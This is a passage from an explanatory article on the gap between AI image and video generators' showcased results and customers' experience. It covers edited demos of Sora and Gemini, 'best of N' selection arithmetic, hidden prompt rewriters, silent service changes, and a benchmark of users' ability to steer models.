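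A second article on the same site, *So what if OpenAI Sora didn't create the mind-blowing Balloon Head video*, took the opposite view. It argued that filmmakers routinely repair their footage, that these filmmakers had produced theirs without a camera, and that the unretouched clips were still remarkable. Tom's Guide agreed that the workflow was ordinary but thought the lack of transparency reflected badly on OpenAI.

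Both sides have a point. The film shows that Sora could produce convincing light through a balloon or a carriage full of plausible faces. It doesn't show that Sora could keep a character the same between shots or follow camera directions, because the team had to select and repair clips to achieve both. Woodman recalled that even people at OpenAI, when shy kids showed them the film, said they hadn't thought Sora could produce such a consistent character.

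OpenAI could have prevented much of the confusion by publishing a few unedited clips alongside the film, with the number of attempts each shot took. Its sentence about editing is accurate, but a viewer could reasonably think it referred only to cutting clips together and adjusting the colours, and not realise that the artists had painted out a man's head.

### Google's Gemini video

A few months earlier, Google had faced a similar complaint about a video for Gemini, its new AI model. In the video, released on 6 December 2023, Gemini appeared to watch a person draw a duck and comment aloud as they drew. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, Google had given the model typed prompts and still frames from the footage. Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real", saying that the prompts and responses were genuine and that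 Google had shortened parts of it.

Google had disclosed some of this. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". In the description below it, which viewers had to expand, Google added that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. Neither notice mentioned the still frames or typed prompts. Viewers had to follow a link to a blog post to learn how Google had made the video.

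The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertising, opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how quickly. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini Capabilities* (2024), Google agreed to unlist the standalone video, so that it no longer appeared in search results, and not to post it on other channels. The video could remain beside the blog post. The division closed the inquiry without reviewing the claims on their merits, but for compliance purposes it would treat them as if it had recommended that Google stop making them.

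Google changed how people appeared to use Gemini and how fast it seemed to reply, while shy kids changed the pictures that Sora produced. Google's changes seem more serious because its video looked like a recording of someone using Gemini, whereas *Air Head* was plainly a short film, and viewers expect films to be edited.

The advertising inquiry is still relevant to *Air Head* because its outcome depended on where people saw the explanation. According to Kelley Drye, the division was not concerned that the video would mislead people who saw it with the blog post. OpenAI's page likewise linked to the making of *Air Head*, but people also saw the film on YouTube, away from that page.

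### Later Sora releases

On 26 November 2024, a group of volunteer testers, all artists, publicly shared access to Sora to protest what they called exploitative practices by OpenAI (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). OpenAI released Sora to paying customers in many countries two weeks later.

The released model was a faster version called Sora Turbo. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), customers could make clips of up to 20 seconds at up to 1080p. They could start from their own images and videos, and could extend, remix and blend clips. A storyboard tool was meant to let them "precisely specify inputs for each frame". These features addressed several of the problems shy kids had described. In principle, a filmmaker could now start every shot from the same picture of Sonny. OpenAI acknowledged that the model often produced unrealistic physics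 and struggled with long, complex actions.

The usage limits made the *Air Head* method impractical for most customers. The Plus plan allowed up to 50 videos a month at 480p. At that rate, 600 clips would take a year and 1,200 would take two. The Pro plan allowed ten times as much use, but 600 clips would still take more than a month. To make a similar film faster, a customer would have needed far better control than shy kids had.

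Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025 with synchronised dialogue and sound. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) calls it "more controllable than prior systems", and the *Sora 2 System Card* also claims better steerability and a wider range of styles. The new Sora app made 10-second clips from prompts or photos. Its "cameo" feature let users put themselves, or friends who had given permission, into videos, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). Users could therefore reuse a real person's likeness from clip to clip.

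The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was impressed by Sora 2 but found that it did not always follow instructions. In *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, Mowshowitz advised readers to assume that the official examples were the best the model could do. Clips on social media were not representative either, because users shared the funniest, most impressive or most outrageous ones.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of computing power. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the API. Customers can no longer test how much control the later versions gave them. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the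 company planned to bring it back.

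## OpenAI's "best of N" captions and what selected samples reveal

Viewers of *Air Head* could not tell from the film how much footage its makers had discarded. OpenAI gave this kind of information for some examples when it launched GPT-4o image generation as the default in ChatGPT on 25 March 2025, exactly a year after presenting the film. The launch page, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), has captions such as "Best of 8" beside these examples. OpenAI does not define the phrase, but it presumably means that someone generated eight images and chose the best.

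| Kind of task | Example | Best of |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | Poster with 15 words in set positions | 1 |
| Simple edit | Add a detective hat and a monocle to a cat | 1 |
| Change of look | Turn the cat into a scene from a video game | 1 |
| Reframing | Show the game in landscape, from further away | 2 |
| Many objects | 16 different objects in a 4 × 4 grid | 5 |
| New screen, same design | Menu with the cat's equipment and quests | 8 |
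| Dense text | Whiteboard with about 50 handwritten words | 8 |
| Same scene, new viewpoint | Selfie in front of the whiteboard | 8 |
| Dense text | Two witches reading a pole covered in street signs | ~8 |
| Design from reference images | Labelled vehicle with triangular wheels | ~16 |
| Same design, new scene | The vehicle in a photo of New York | ~16 |

These 11 pictures came from about 74 attempts, or roughly one in seven. Cederberg's guess for *Air Head* was one in 300.

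### Did harder tasks need more attempts?

The counts broadly rise with the difficulty of the request. The simple edits have the lowest counts, and the highest are for a vehicle with triangular wheels, which hardly exists in photographs. The four cat pictures form a sequence in which each prompt builds on the previous image, and their counts rise from 1 to 8 as the requests become more complicated.

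One reason is that a picture with many requirements can fail in many ways. Suppose the model draws each word correctly 97% of the time, and errors are independent. It would get all 15 words on the poster right in 63% of attempts (0.97¹⁵), but all 50 words on the whiteboard right in only 22%.

However, the counts show how many images OpenAI made, which may be more than it needed. Six of the 11 counts are 8 or 16, which suggests that staff generated images in batches of eight and picked a favourite. The first image in a batch might have been good enough. Staff may also have made more images for the examples they cared about most, such as the whiteboard at the top of the page.

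The captions contain very little evidence about style. Turning the cat into a video game took one attempt, but most of the pictures in the page's section on photorealism and style don't list the number of attempts.

### Estimating the success rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

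1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.10 and N = 16, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. A model that fails nine times out of ten will usually still produce at least one good picture for the launch page. A p of about 0.042 is enough for an even chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

Readers want to estimate p from the caption, which is much harder. A good picture labelled "Best of 16" shows that at least one attempt succeeded, but all 16 might have. The caption therefore sets no upper limit on p and only a weak lower limit, since even a p of 0.3% would produce at least one success in 16 attempts about 5% of the time.

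The word "best" and the multiples of eight suggest that OpenAI compared finished batches. If it had instead stopped at the first success, the estimate would be better. "Best of 16" would then mean 15 failures followed by a success, and the most likely value of p would be 1/16, or about 6%. A p above 18% would be hard to believe, because fewer than 5% of such runs would last 16 attempts.

OpenAI's captions would have been more useful if they had given the number of successes as well as the number of attempts. A caption of "5 of 16 acceptable", for example, would have let readers estimate the success rate at 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 59%.

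### How far the best attempt is above the average

The quality of many pictures is a matter of degree, especially in style. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 16 attempts is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. If the average score is 60 out of 100 and the standard deviation is 10, the picture on the launch page would typically score about 78. The best of eight would score about 74, so the second eight attempts add much less than the first eight.

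The size of this advantage depends on how much the attempts vary, which readers can't tell from the captions. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 10, the best of 16 would score only about 64, and customers would hardly notice the effect of the selection.

Another calculation works whatever the distribution. Suppose a customer makes one attempt with the same prompt and model that OpenAI used for N attempts. Before anyone looks at the images, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the customer's attempt beats OpenAI's choice with probability 1/(N + 1). If the customer makes m attempts, the chance that at least one beats it is

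m / (N + m)

One attempt has a 6% chance of beating a "Best of 16" picture, and 16 attempts have a 50% chance. A 90% chance takes 144 attempts. OpenAI warned that an image often took up to a minute, so making 144 one after another could take well over two hours.

| N | Chance of a success if p = 0.10 | p for an even chance of a success | Average lead of the best attempt, in standard deviations | Chance that one new attempt beats it |
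|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 29% | 0.56 | 33% |
| 5 | 41% | 13% | 1.16 | 17% |
| 8 | 57% | 8% | 1.42 | 11% |
| 16 | 81% | 4% | 1.77 | 6% |

Readers were already debating what the captions meant on launch day, in the Hacker News thread *4o Image Generation*, started by meetpateltech. One suspected that companies pick the best results from hundreds of prompts. Another pointed to the captions, including a "best of 4" that isn't among the 11 above, and hoped that they gave the true odds of getting an image that good. That is nearly right, since the last column of the table puts the odds of beating a "Best of 8" at one in nine. But those odds apply only if customers use the same prompt, and they usually want a different picture.

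### What breaks the arithmetic

These formulas assume that the attempts are independent, that they all have the same chance of success, and that the standard of success stays fixed, but any of these assumptions can fail.

The chance of success varies between prompts, so calculating from the average can overstate how often at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt for half of all prompts and no chance for the rest. The average is 10%, which would imply an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. The actual figure is 49%, because the model succeeds at least once on 97% of the possible prompts and never on the others.

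Some requests were impossible or nearly so. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni) Native Image Generation*, asked for images at seven resolutions, from 256 × 256 to 16,384 × 16,384 pixels. GPT-4o produced only three fixed sizes and refused the largest request, so more attempts would not have helped. Similarly, several people in the Hacker News thread asked for a clock showing a particular time and got one showing 10:10, the usual time in pictures of clocks.

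Those Hacker News reports also show that a customer's p can differ from OpenAI's for reasons unrelated to luck. OpenAI was rolling out the new generator gradually, and some people in the thread were probably still getting images from its predecessor, DALL-E. Others had to work out which model had generated their image before they could judge it.

Selection can also happen in the choice of prompts, and OpenAI's captions don't show how many prompts it tried and abandoned. If staff tried ten prompts once each, and each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 65%. OpenAI could then truthfully label that picture "Best of 1". Cao and colleagues also chose their prompts by hand. They mention "occasional instability and randomness" but report no failure rates, so readers can't use their many example images to estimate how often prompts fail.

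The person choosing the sample may also change their standard of success. They may start out wanting every street sign to be right, then settle for the most attractive picture when none of the eight is fully correct. If staff reworded the prompt between attempts, the later attempts benefited from the earlier ones, so a customer who copies the final prompt could do better than the caption implies.

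### Captions without a number

A label such as Peebles and Xie's "selected samples" is honest but gives readers almost no way to estimate p. An even chance of at least one success requires a p of 29% if the researchers chose from two images, but only 0.07% if they chose from 1,000. Readers who don't know N can't tell these cases apart. They learn only that the model can produce the picture, which is still worth knowing if nobody has managed it before.

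Knowing N also makes comparisons fairer. Ye and colleagues showed the best of four pictures from each method, which gave IP-Adapter and its rivals the same advantage. This still favours methods whose results vary widely, because their best attempt is further above their average.

### When selection is fair

Showing the best of several images isn't misleading if customers also choose from several. DALL-E 2 gave users ten images per prompt, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. For a product like that, the best of ten reasonably represents what a user would keep, and a single random output would understate the product's quality. Some outside testers allow for this by fixing the number of attempts in advance. Davis (2025) allowed three per task in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*.

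The comparison is fair only if the customer can afford as many attempts as the company made. For GPT Image 2, which OpenAI released in April 2026, The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* lists developer prices of $0.006 for a square low-quality image and $0.211 for a high-quality one. Sixteen attempts per picture would cost about 10 cents at low quality or $3.38 at high quality. That is cheap for a designer making one poster, but expensive for a shop that needs 10,000 product pictures.

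Someone also has to recognise the best image. A person can see at a glance which of 16 elephants looks most like a watercolour, but finding the whiteboard without a spelling mistake means reading about 800 words. If a program posts every picture to a website unchecked, the quality of the average attempt matters rather than that of the best one.

### Did later launches keep the captions?

OpenAI dropped the "best of N" captions from its next major image launch, GPT Image 1.5, in December 2025. In *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), OpenAI says it reran many of the March examples and the results "remain imperfect". The page shows pairs of images made from the same prompt, labelled "New" and "Previous", instead of attempt counts. One prompt asks for 36 objects in a 6 × 6 grid, more than twice as many as in March.

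Pairs like these are an improvement because they control for the prompt, but they are very sensitive to unequal selection. Suppose the two models were equally good, and the new image was the best of eight while the old one was a single attempt. The new image would be better 8 times out of 9, because each of the nine images is equally likely to be the best. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but readers can't rule it out without knowing how many images each model generated.

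The Hungarian edition of OpenAI's announcement, *Megérkezett az új ChatGPT Images* (2025), describes a new poster of deep-sea creatures as about 70% correct, with some remaining scientific errors. This is unusually frank for a launch page, but the 70% refers to the content of one picture, not the share of attempts that succeed.

Attempts have since become harder to count. According to The Decoder, the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can reason and search the web before drawing, and can produce up to eight images from one prompt. These are meant to form a consistent set, such as the pages of a manga, rather than eight attempts at one picture. A "Best of 1" caption could now refer to a set of eight images, all of which have to be good. If a system also drafts and rejects images before showing any, one request could include several hidden attempts. The customer would benefit from those too,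 so the fairest unit to count would be the request, reported with its cost and waiting time.

In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026), OpenAI promised more reliable editing over many turns and illustrated it with videos made up of successive images. The text does not include the number of attempts behind them. This number matters because every edit in a sequence has to succeed. A model that gets each edit right 80% of the time would complete five in a row in only about 33% of conversations. Someone who could choose from eight attempts at every step would almost always succeed, and viewers could not tell from the finished video whether the images had been selected this way.

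## Google's prompt rewriters and what a hosted product adds to a model

Many hosted services rewrite a customer's prompt before the image or video model receives it. ChatGPT lengthened the prompts for *Air Head*, and the filmmakers could see the longer versions, but most users never see this step. Google has documented it unusually well for its image generator Imagen and its video generator Veo, both of which it offered to developers through Google Cloud.

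### The rewriter and its off switch

According to Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, a language model adds detail to the prompt to get higher-quality images. The rewriter was on by default for the standard, fast and ultra versions of Imagen 4 and for `imagen-3.0-generate-002`. Developers could turn it off by setting `enhancePrompt` to false. Google warned that turning it off might affect image quality and how closely the images matched the prompt. It also warned that the fast version of Imagen 4 could do badly on complex prompts with the rewriter on.

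In Google's example, a developer requests two images of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in oils in the style of Van Gogh. The rewriter produces a different prompt of more than 100 words for each image. Both prompts add thick brushstrokes, dramatic shadows and a background of blue, green and yellow. If the images have convincing brushwork, it is unclear whether the image model could have produced it from Van Gogh's name alone or needed the longer description.

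The API returned the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. The raccoon prompt has 18, so its author could read both versions. Users who wrote longer prompts, such as a detailed 40-word description of paper, pigment and light, could not check how the rewriter had changed their wording.

Veo 2 had a similar rewriter, also on by default. According to Google's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*, it could add a description of the video, camera motions, a transcription and sound effects. The same warning and 30-word rule applied. Documentation from Runware and Vercel, which resell access, gives some idea of the controls in later versions. Runware describes the rewriter as always active for Veo 3, and Vercel lists a rewriter setting for Veo 3.1 that is on by default.

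### What replaced these models

All five models have passed the retirement dates Google set, which were 30 June 2026 for Veo 2 and Imagen 3 and 17 August 2026 for Imagen 4. That August, a developer reported in the forum post *Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 publisher models return 404* that a new Google Cloud project could not access any Imagen model, although Google's newer image models worked. Google's instructions for turning off the prompt rewriter are therefore probably only of historical interest.

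Google now directs Imagen developers to its Gemini image models, known as Nano Banana. The Chinese edition of its migration guide, *從 Imagen 遷移至 Gemini Nano Banana 模型*, recommends Nano Banana 2.1 with a high "thinking level" in place of standard Imagen 4 and with a minimal level in place of the fast version. According to *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Gemini image models always reason in text before drawing. This reasoning can do much the same job as a prompt rewriter, but developers can't turn it off completely.

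Developers have lost other controls too. Imagen 4 could return up to four images per request, but Gemini image models return one, according to Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*. The Gemini models also add a digital watermark to every image, which was optional in Imagen.

Google recommends Veo 3.1 in place of Veo 2 for video. Veo 3.1 accepts up to three reference images, which can keep a character consistent or supply a style, according to Google's *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API*. This gave customers a way to control style without words.

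### One prompt through a hosted service

If a customer sends "an elephant in a watercolour style" to a hosted service, the rewriter could strengthen the style by adding wet washes and rough paper, or weaken it by adding "sharp focus" and "fine detail". A rewriter that adds a style to every prompt could also make the customer's own style words seem to matter less, because "an elephant" alone might already produce an illustration.

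Rewriters sometimes add styles that the user didn't request. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues sent 8,960 prompts to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 and collected the rewritten versions. In one example, a Finnish prompt for a lawyer in Finland became a request for a "stylized illustration" in a "modern digital art style", with snow-dusted buildings and a flag.

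They mainly studied cultural stereotypes and tested whether the rewriter caused them. They gave original and rewritten prompts from GPT-Image to two open models without rewriters, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, and kept all other settings the same. Another model then described the images. Words such as "kangaroo" for Australia and "cobblestone" for the UK were distinctive only in descriptions of images from the rewritten prompts. For each image model, 13–15 terms became significantly more common and only one or two became less common. The test covered four English-speaking contexts and did not measure artistic style, but the same design would work for that too.

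The company may also replace the next stage, the image model, or run a faster version of it. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how this changes details the prompt leaves open, such as colour. Suppose a slow model draws a car red half the time and its fast replacement draws it red 70% of the time. Each picture looks fine, but the usual result has changed. Across 14 pairs of models, the shift in colour ranged from 0.054 to 0.303. If those figures are the share of images that would have to change colour to restore the original mix, the largest shift affects about three images in ten. People who labelled 1,000 images put the shifts in the same order.

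A faster model might therefore give the elephant brighter or duller colours by default, and the customer might think the word "watercolour" had caused it. The language model that rewrites the prompt can change separately from the image model. With GPT-Image, developers can choose the rewriting model, so two people using the same image model may get different pictures.

The safety filter can reject the prompt or withhold the finished image. Sora rejected a prompt that named the director Darren Aronofsky, and a customer who replaces an artist's name with a vaguer description may get a weaker style. A filter that withheld more photographs than paintings would instead make a painterly style seem stronger, because the images the customer received would look more painterly than the model's usual output. When Imagen returned fewer images than requested, it could include a reason, but the customer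 still could not see the missing images.

Filters can also be very uneven. In Urman and colleagues' test, DALL-E 3 produced no image for 72% of the political prompts about mainland China, even with up to 25 attempts per prompt, compared with less than 17% for English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 produced an image for every prompt in the study. These differences would not be visible in a demonstration that used only permitted prompts.

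Finally, the service may process the model's output. Gemini Omni Flash, a video model that Google fully released in August 2026, produces 720p video by default and uses upscaling for 1080p and 4K. An upscaler has to invent fine detail, so it could add convincing paper grain to a watercolour or turn soft washes into hard edges. Compression could then blur the grain. Differences in brushwork between two 4K clips may therefore come largely from the upscaler.

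### Separating the rewriter from the model

A service with an off switch and a seed setting makes it possible to measure the rewriter's effect. Google's *Generate deterministic images* lists both among the settings for an Imagen request. The test needs each subject in two versions, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in a watercolour style", with the rewriter on and off. With 50 subjects and eight seeds, that makes 1,600 images. Judges who don't know the settings then decide which images look like watercolours. They might get these results:

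| Setting | No style in the prompt | "In a watercolour style" |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter off | 2% | 60% |
| Rewriter on | 10% | 90% |

In this invented example, the style words add 58 percentage points without the rewriter and 80 with it, so the image model follows the instruction fairly well on its own and the rewriter adds another 22 points. The rewriter also makes some elephants look like watercolours even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, which comparing only the two figures in the right-hand column would not show.

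The rewritten text can change the composition even with the same seed. The rewriter may also produce different text each time, as it did for the raccoon. Testers should therefore keep every prompt under 30 words, save the rewritten version, and submit that version with the rewriter off and the seed unchanged. If the new image matches the one made with the rewriter on, the switch changes only the text; otherwise, it may also affect something else.

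In November 2026, Chu and colleagues ran a similar on/off test with three commercial models on Alibaba's official service, to see whether image and video models could answer a question written inside a picture. Each model received a card with a question and an empty answer box, along with a fixed instruction that did not contain the answer. The tasks included copying a string, doing arithmetic and recalling facts. They kept the card, instruction, seed and model the same and changed only the rewriter setting.

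| Model | Correct, rewriter off | Correct, rewriter on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro (images) | 0% | 91.7% |
| Wan2.6-Image (images) | 0% | 81.7% |
| Wan 3.0 (video, last frame) | 0% | 83.3% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 60 questions per model, but the effect is too large to be chance. With the rewriter off, the two image models left every box empty, and the video model either left them empty or scribbled in them.

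The rewriter helped by solving the question and putting the answer in the prompt. Chu and colleagues could not edit the hidden prompts on Alibaba's service, so they tested this on open models. When they deleted only the answer from the rewritten prompt, accuracy fell to about zero, because the image models could only draw an answer they were given.

The gap would almost certainly be much smaller for style. Image models learn from captions that words like "watercolour" go with a certain look, so they don't need another model to describe it. The rewriter might matter more for an instruction such as "in the style popular in Paris in 1910", which requires working out what that style was.

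The researchers could not run the on/off test on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 or Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Nano Banana 2.1, because users cannot disable the language model in them. The three systems answered 92–98% of the questions correctly. These scores are a fair measure of what customers get, but they don't show how much the image generator contributes.

### Changes that customers aren't told about

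A test result applies only while the service stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider keeps the model but changes something like the filters or default settings, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model. Google announced Imagen's retirement months ahead, and Midjourney announced its new style system for V7, but a change to a rewriter's hidden instructions would be much harder to notice.

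No published study appears to have tracked a hosted image or video model for unannounced changes. The closest evidence is about language models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test of 189 services from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single token from each service and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. Thirty-four of the changes involved models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable.

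Image services generally return a picture without such probabilities, so customers could instead save a request with a fixed seed and repeat it every week. In Chu and colleagues' test, repeated runs on Alibaba's service matched to within 0.55 grey levels, so a much larger difference would suggest that something had changed. Customers could also run the request both with and without the rewriter each time. If only the images made with the rewriter changed, the rewriter would be the likely cause.

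A customer may also want to check that a service is running the model it advertises. *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) considers a reseller that advertises DALL-E 3 but secretly uses the much cheaper Stable Diffusion 1.4, and proposes optimised prompts for detecting such substitutions.

Companies' documentation is not enough to settle the matter. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine AI companies on how well they disclose changes to their models after release. The average was 16.4 out of 37. All nine offered dated or numbered model versions, but none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model being served was the one tested in its safety evaluations. The scorecard covers AI models in general and measures disclosure, not how often undisclosed changes happen.

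Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI, but around March 2026 its service began returning an empty field instead of the rewritten prompt. Users could no longer check how their prompts were rewritten, although the rewriting continued.

### Seedance 2.0 and photos of real people

A company can also restrict a feature between the first demonstrations and the official launch. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 can take a subject, motion, visual effects or style from reference material. In early February 2026, clips made with it spread widely on Chinese social media, including one of someone playing basketball with LeBron James.

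On 9 February, the operators of Jimeng, ByteDance's app for Seedance in China, said they would stop accepting realistic photos or videos of people as reference subjects. They said they were responding to user feedback and wanted a "healthy and sustainable creative environment" (TechNode, 2026). ByteDance also began requiring users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar. When Seedance 2.0 officially launched on 12 February, it blocked direct uploads of celebrity faces, according to Sixth Tone.

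Even if the early clips were genuine, customers at launch could no longer make the ones that depended on a celebrity's photo. The restriction targeted people's likenesses, so a watercolour landscape should still have worked as a style reference, but a portrait photo might not have, even if the user wanted only its lighting.

Customers outside China had to wait longer. Caixin Global (2026) reported on 17 March that ByteDance had halted the global release amid a copyright dispute. By 26 March the company had begun releasing the model internationally through its video editor CapCut and was adding safeguards, according to the OECD's *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026).

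## A benchmark of whether users can reach the image they want

Customers may not get the pictures they have in mind even when a product runs a good model with no hidden changes or blocked features. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens with text prompts. The paper distinguishes a model's producibility, which is the range and quality of the outputs it can generate, from its steerability. Steerability is how close a user with a particular goal can get to the best output the model can produce for that goal.

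### Two gaps

The researchers give every possible picture a reward, r, for how well it serves one user's goal. The user's shortfall is then the sum of two gaps:

r(best) − r(user) = [r(best) − r(model)] + [r(model) − r(user)]

Here r(best) is the reward of the ideal picture, r(model) is the reward of the best picture this model can produce, and r(user) is the reward of the picture the user ends up with. The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap.

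Suppose someone wants a watercolour elephant for a book cover, and the ideal picture would score 100. Model A could produce one that scores 95, but the user only gets to 60. The shortfall of 40 consists of a 5-point producibility gap and a 35-point steerability gap. Model B can't do better than 80, but the user gets to 75, so its producibility gap is 20 and its steerability gap is 5. Model A would look better in a launch gallery, but this user would get a better picture from model B.

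Common quality metrics such as FID measure only the first gap. Steerability alone isn't enough either, because a model that could draw only one elephant would have a steerability gap of zero. Vafa and colleagues showed the trade-off by restricting Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to one, two or three seeds. People could then reproduce its pictures more closely, but the restricted model came less close to matching pictures from other models.

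### A goal the model can certainly reach

Measuring the steerability gap is difficult because researchers usually don't know exactly what a user wants or how close the model can get to it. Vafa and colleagues solve both problems by generating a picture, showing it to a person, and asking them to reproduce it with the same model. The goal is then known, and the model can produce it because it has already done so. The producibility gap is therefore zero, and any difference between the two pictures is the steerability gap.

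The benchmark covered ten models: four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, DALL-E 2 and 3, two versions of FLUX, Ideogram v2 Turbo and Photon Flash. Each model generated goal images from random captions in a large collection. Then 277 people recruited online each tried to reproduce two goal images, for a total of 554. They had five attempts per goal and saw the result of each prompt before writing the next. Other people supplied 18,550 ratings of the resulting 2,770 images.

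Participants saw neither the caption nor the seed behind the goal image, so an exact copy was practically impossible. In a separate survey, the researchers let people choose seeds on the eight models that allow it. Average similarity to the goal was 0.674 with that choice and 0.672 without it. These scores come from DreamSim, a network trained to imitate human judgements of how alike two images are.

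### What people achieved

Raters imagined wanting the goal image and getting the participant's version instead. They said they would be dissatisfied in 60% of cases ("very unsatisfied" in 27%) and "very satisfied" in only 10%. Photon Flash had the highest similarity ratings and DALL-E 2 the lowest, but the models didn't differ much.

The 60% does not measure how often everyday use fails. The raters compared each picture with one specific image, whereas someone who asks for a watercolour elephant would probably accept many different elephants. But the participants could look at their goal while they wrote, which customers with only a vague idea of what they want cannot do.

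Practice helped only modestly. Raters judged the fifth attempt closer to the goal than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With 554 goals, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the improvement is real. The rates for individual models ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash, but with about 55 goals per model, each has a margin of error of roughly 12 or 13 points, which makes them a poor basis for ranking the models.

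The DreamSim scores are somewhat more encouraging. On the eight models that allow seeds, average similarity to the target rose from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth when people could not choose the seed. Any one person's last picture could still easily be worse than their first.

To find out whether the users or the models were at fault, raters judged whether each prompt better described the goal picture or the picture the model had made from it. They chose the goal 54% of the time for first attempts and 62% for last attempts. If a model follows prompts closely, raters should rarely choose the goal, because the other picture was made from the prompt. The 54% is weak evidence that the models fell short, since a figure near 50% could also mean that both pictures fit equally well, but the 62% suggests that people's descriptions were often better than the models' response to them.

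### How much was luck?

Someone who tries five prompts may get closer to the goal without learning anything, because one happens to work. Vafa and colleagues estimated this effect using 100 of the participants' sessions. They gave GPT-4o the person's first prompt and asked for four variations, without showing it the goal or any of the images. They then compared the best blind attempt with the person's own best.

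The blind rewrites achieved 52% of the human improvement with four rewrites and 87% with 20. OpenAI's staff had the same advantage of extra attempts when they picked the best of several images for a launch page.

However, the rewrites weren't purely random. The researchers asked GPT-4o for "more detailed variations", and the goal images came from a collection of unusually detailed captions, so adding plausible detail may have brought the pictures closer to the goal. The 52% therefore includes some skill at writing prompts, and luck alone probably accounts for less than half of what people gained.

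### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

Vafa and colleagues also tested a way to steer after the first prompt without using words. The user writes one prompt, which can't be changed later, and gets a picture. The system then suggests two variations, and the user picks one or keeps the current picture. This happens four times. Midjourney's Style Creator finds styles in a similar way.

To make a variation, the system mixes fresh noise into the starting noise:

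z′ = [(1 − s)z + sε] / √((1 − s)² + s²)

Here z is the noise behind the current picture, ε is fresh noise, and s sets the proportion of fresh noise. If one number in z is 1.0 and its counterpart in ε is −0.5, the result is 0.94 at s = 0.1 and 0.35 at s = 0.5. At s = 1, none of the old noise remains. The division keeps the spread of the noise constant, because the model is designed for noise of a particular strength.

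Small changes are useful near the goal and large ones further away, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to choose s for each round. They ran 60,000 simulated sessions in which a program played the user and always picked the picture closest to the goal, as measured by DreamSim. The system made its suggestions without using the goal. It tried ten values of s in each round and gradually favoured those that led to the best final pictures.

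Five hundred people then tested the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, some with ordinary pictures and some with geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe. The table shows the average gain in DreamSim similarity from the first picture to the last, and how often the last picture was closer.

| Method | Gain, ordinary pictures | Last closer | Gain, tiles | Last closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
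| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Choosing pictures, random variations | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing pictures, learned variations | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

The learned version more than doubled the gain in similarity on both kinds of picture, but not the similarity itself, which started from the same kind of first prompt in every method. The ratio is imprecise because the gain of 0.025 has a 95% interval from about 0.005 to 0.045. On ordinary pictures, the difference between learned and random variations could be due to chance.

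The comparison also favours choosing pictures in one respect. A person who dislikes both suggestions can keep the current picture, but a person who rewrites a prompt gets a new picture even if it is worse. The researchers scored the last picture, so a bad fifth prompt counted against text even if the fourth had worked well. Scoring the best picture from each session would have been fairer, since real customers can save their best attempt.

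It is unclear how much the method would help with a better model. On the eight newer models in the main study, rewriting prompts raised similarity by 0.056, about as much as the learned suggestions did on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but the result for text may be weak partly because Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old model that was bad at following prompts.

### Newer models

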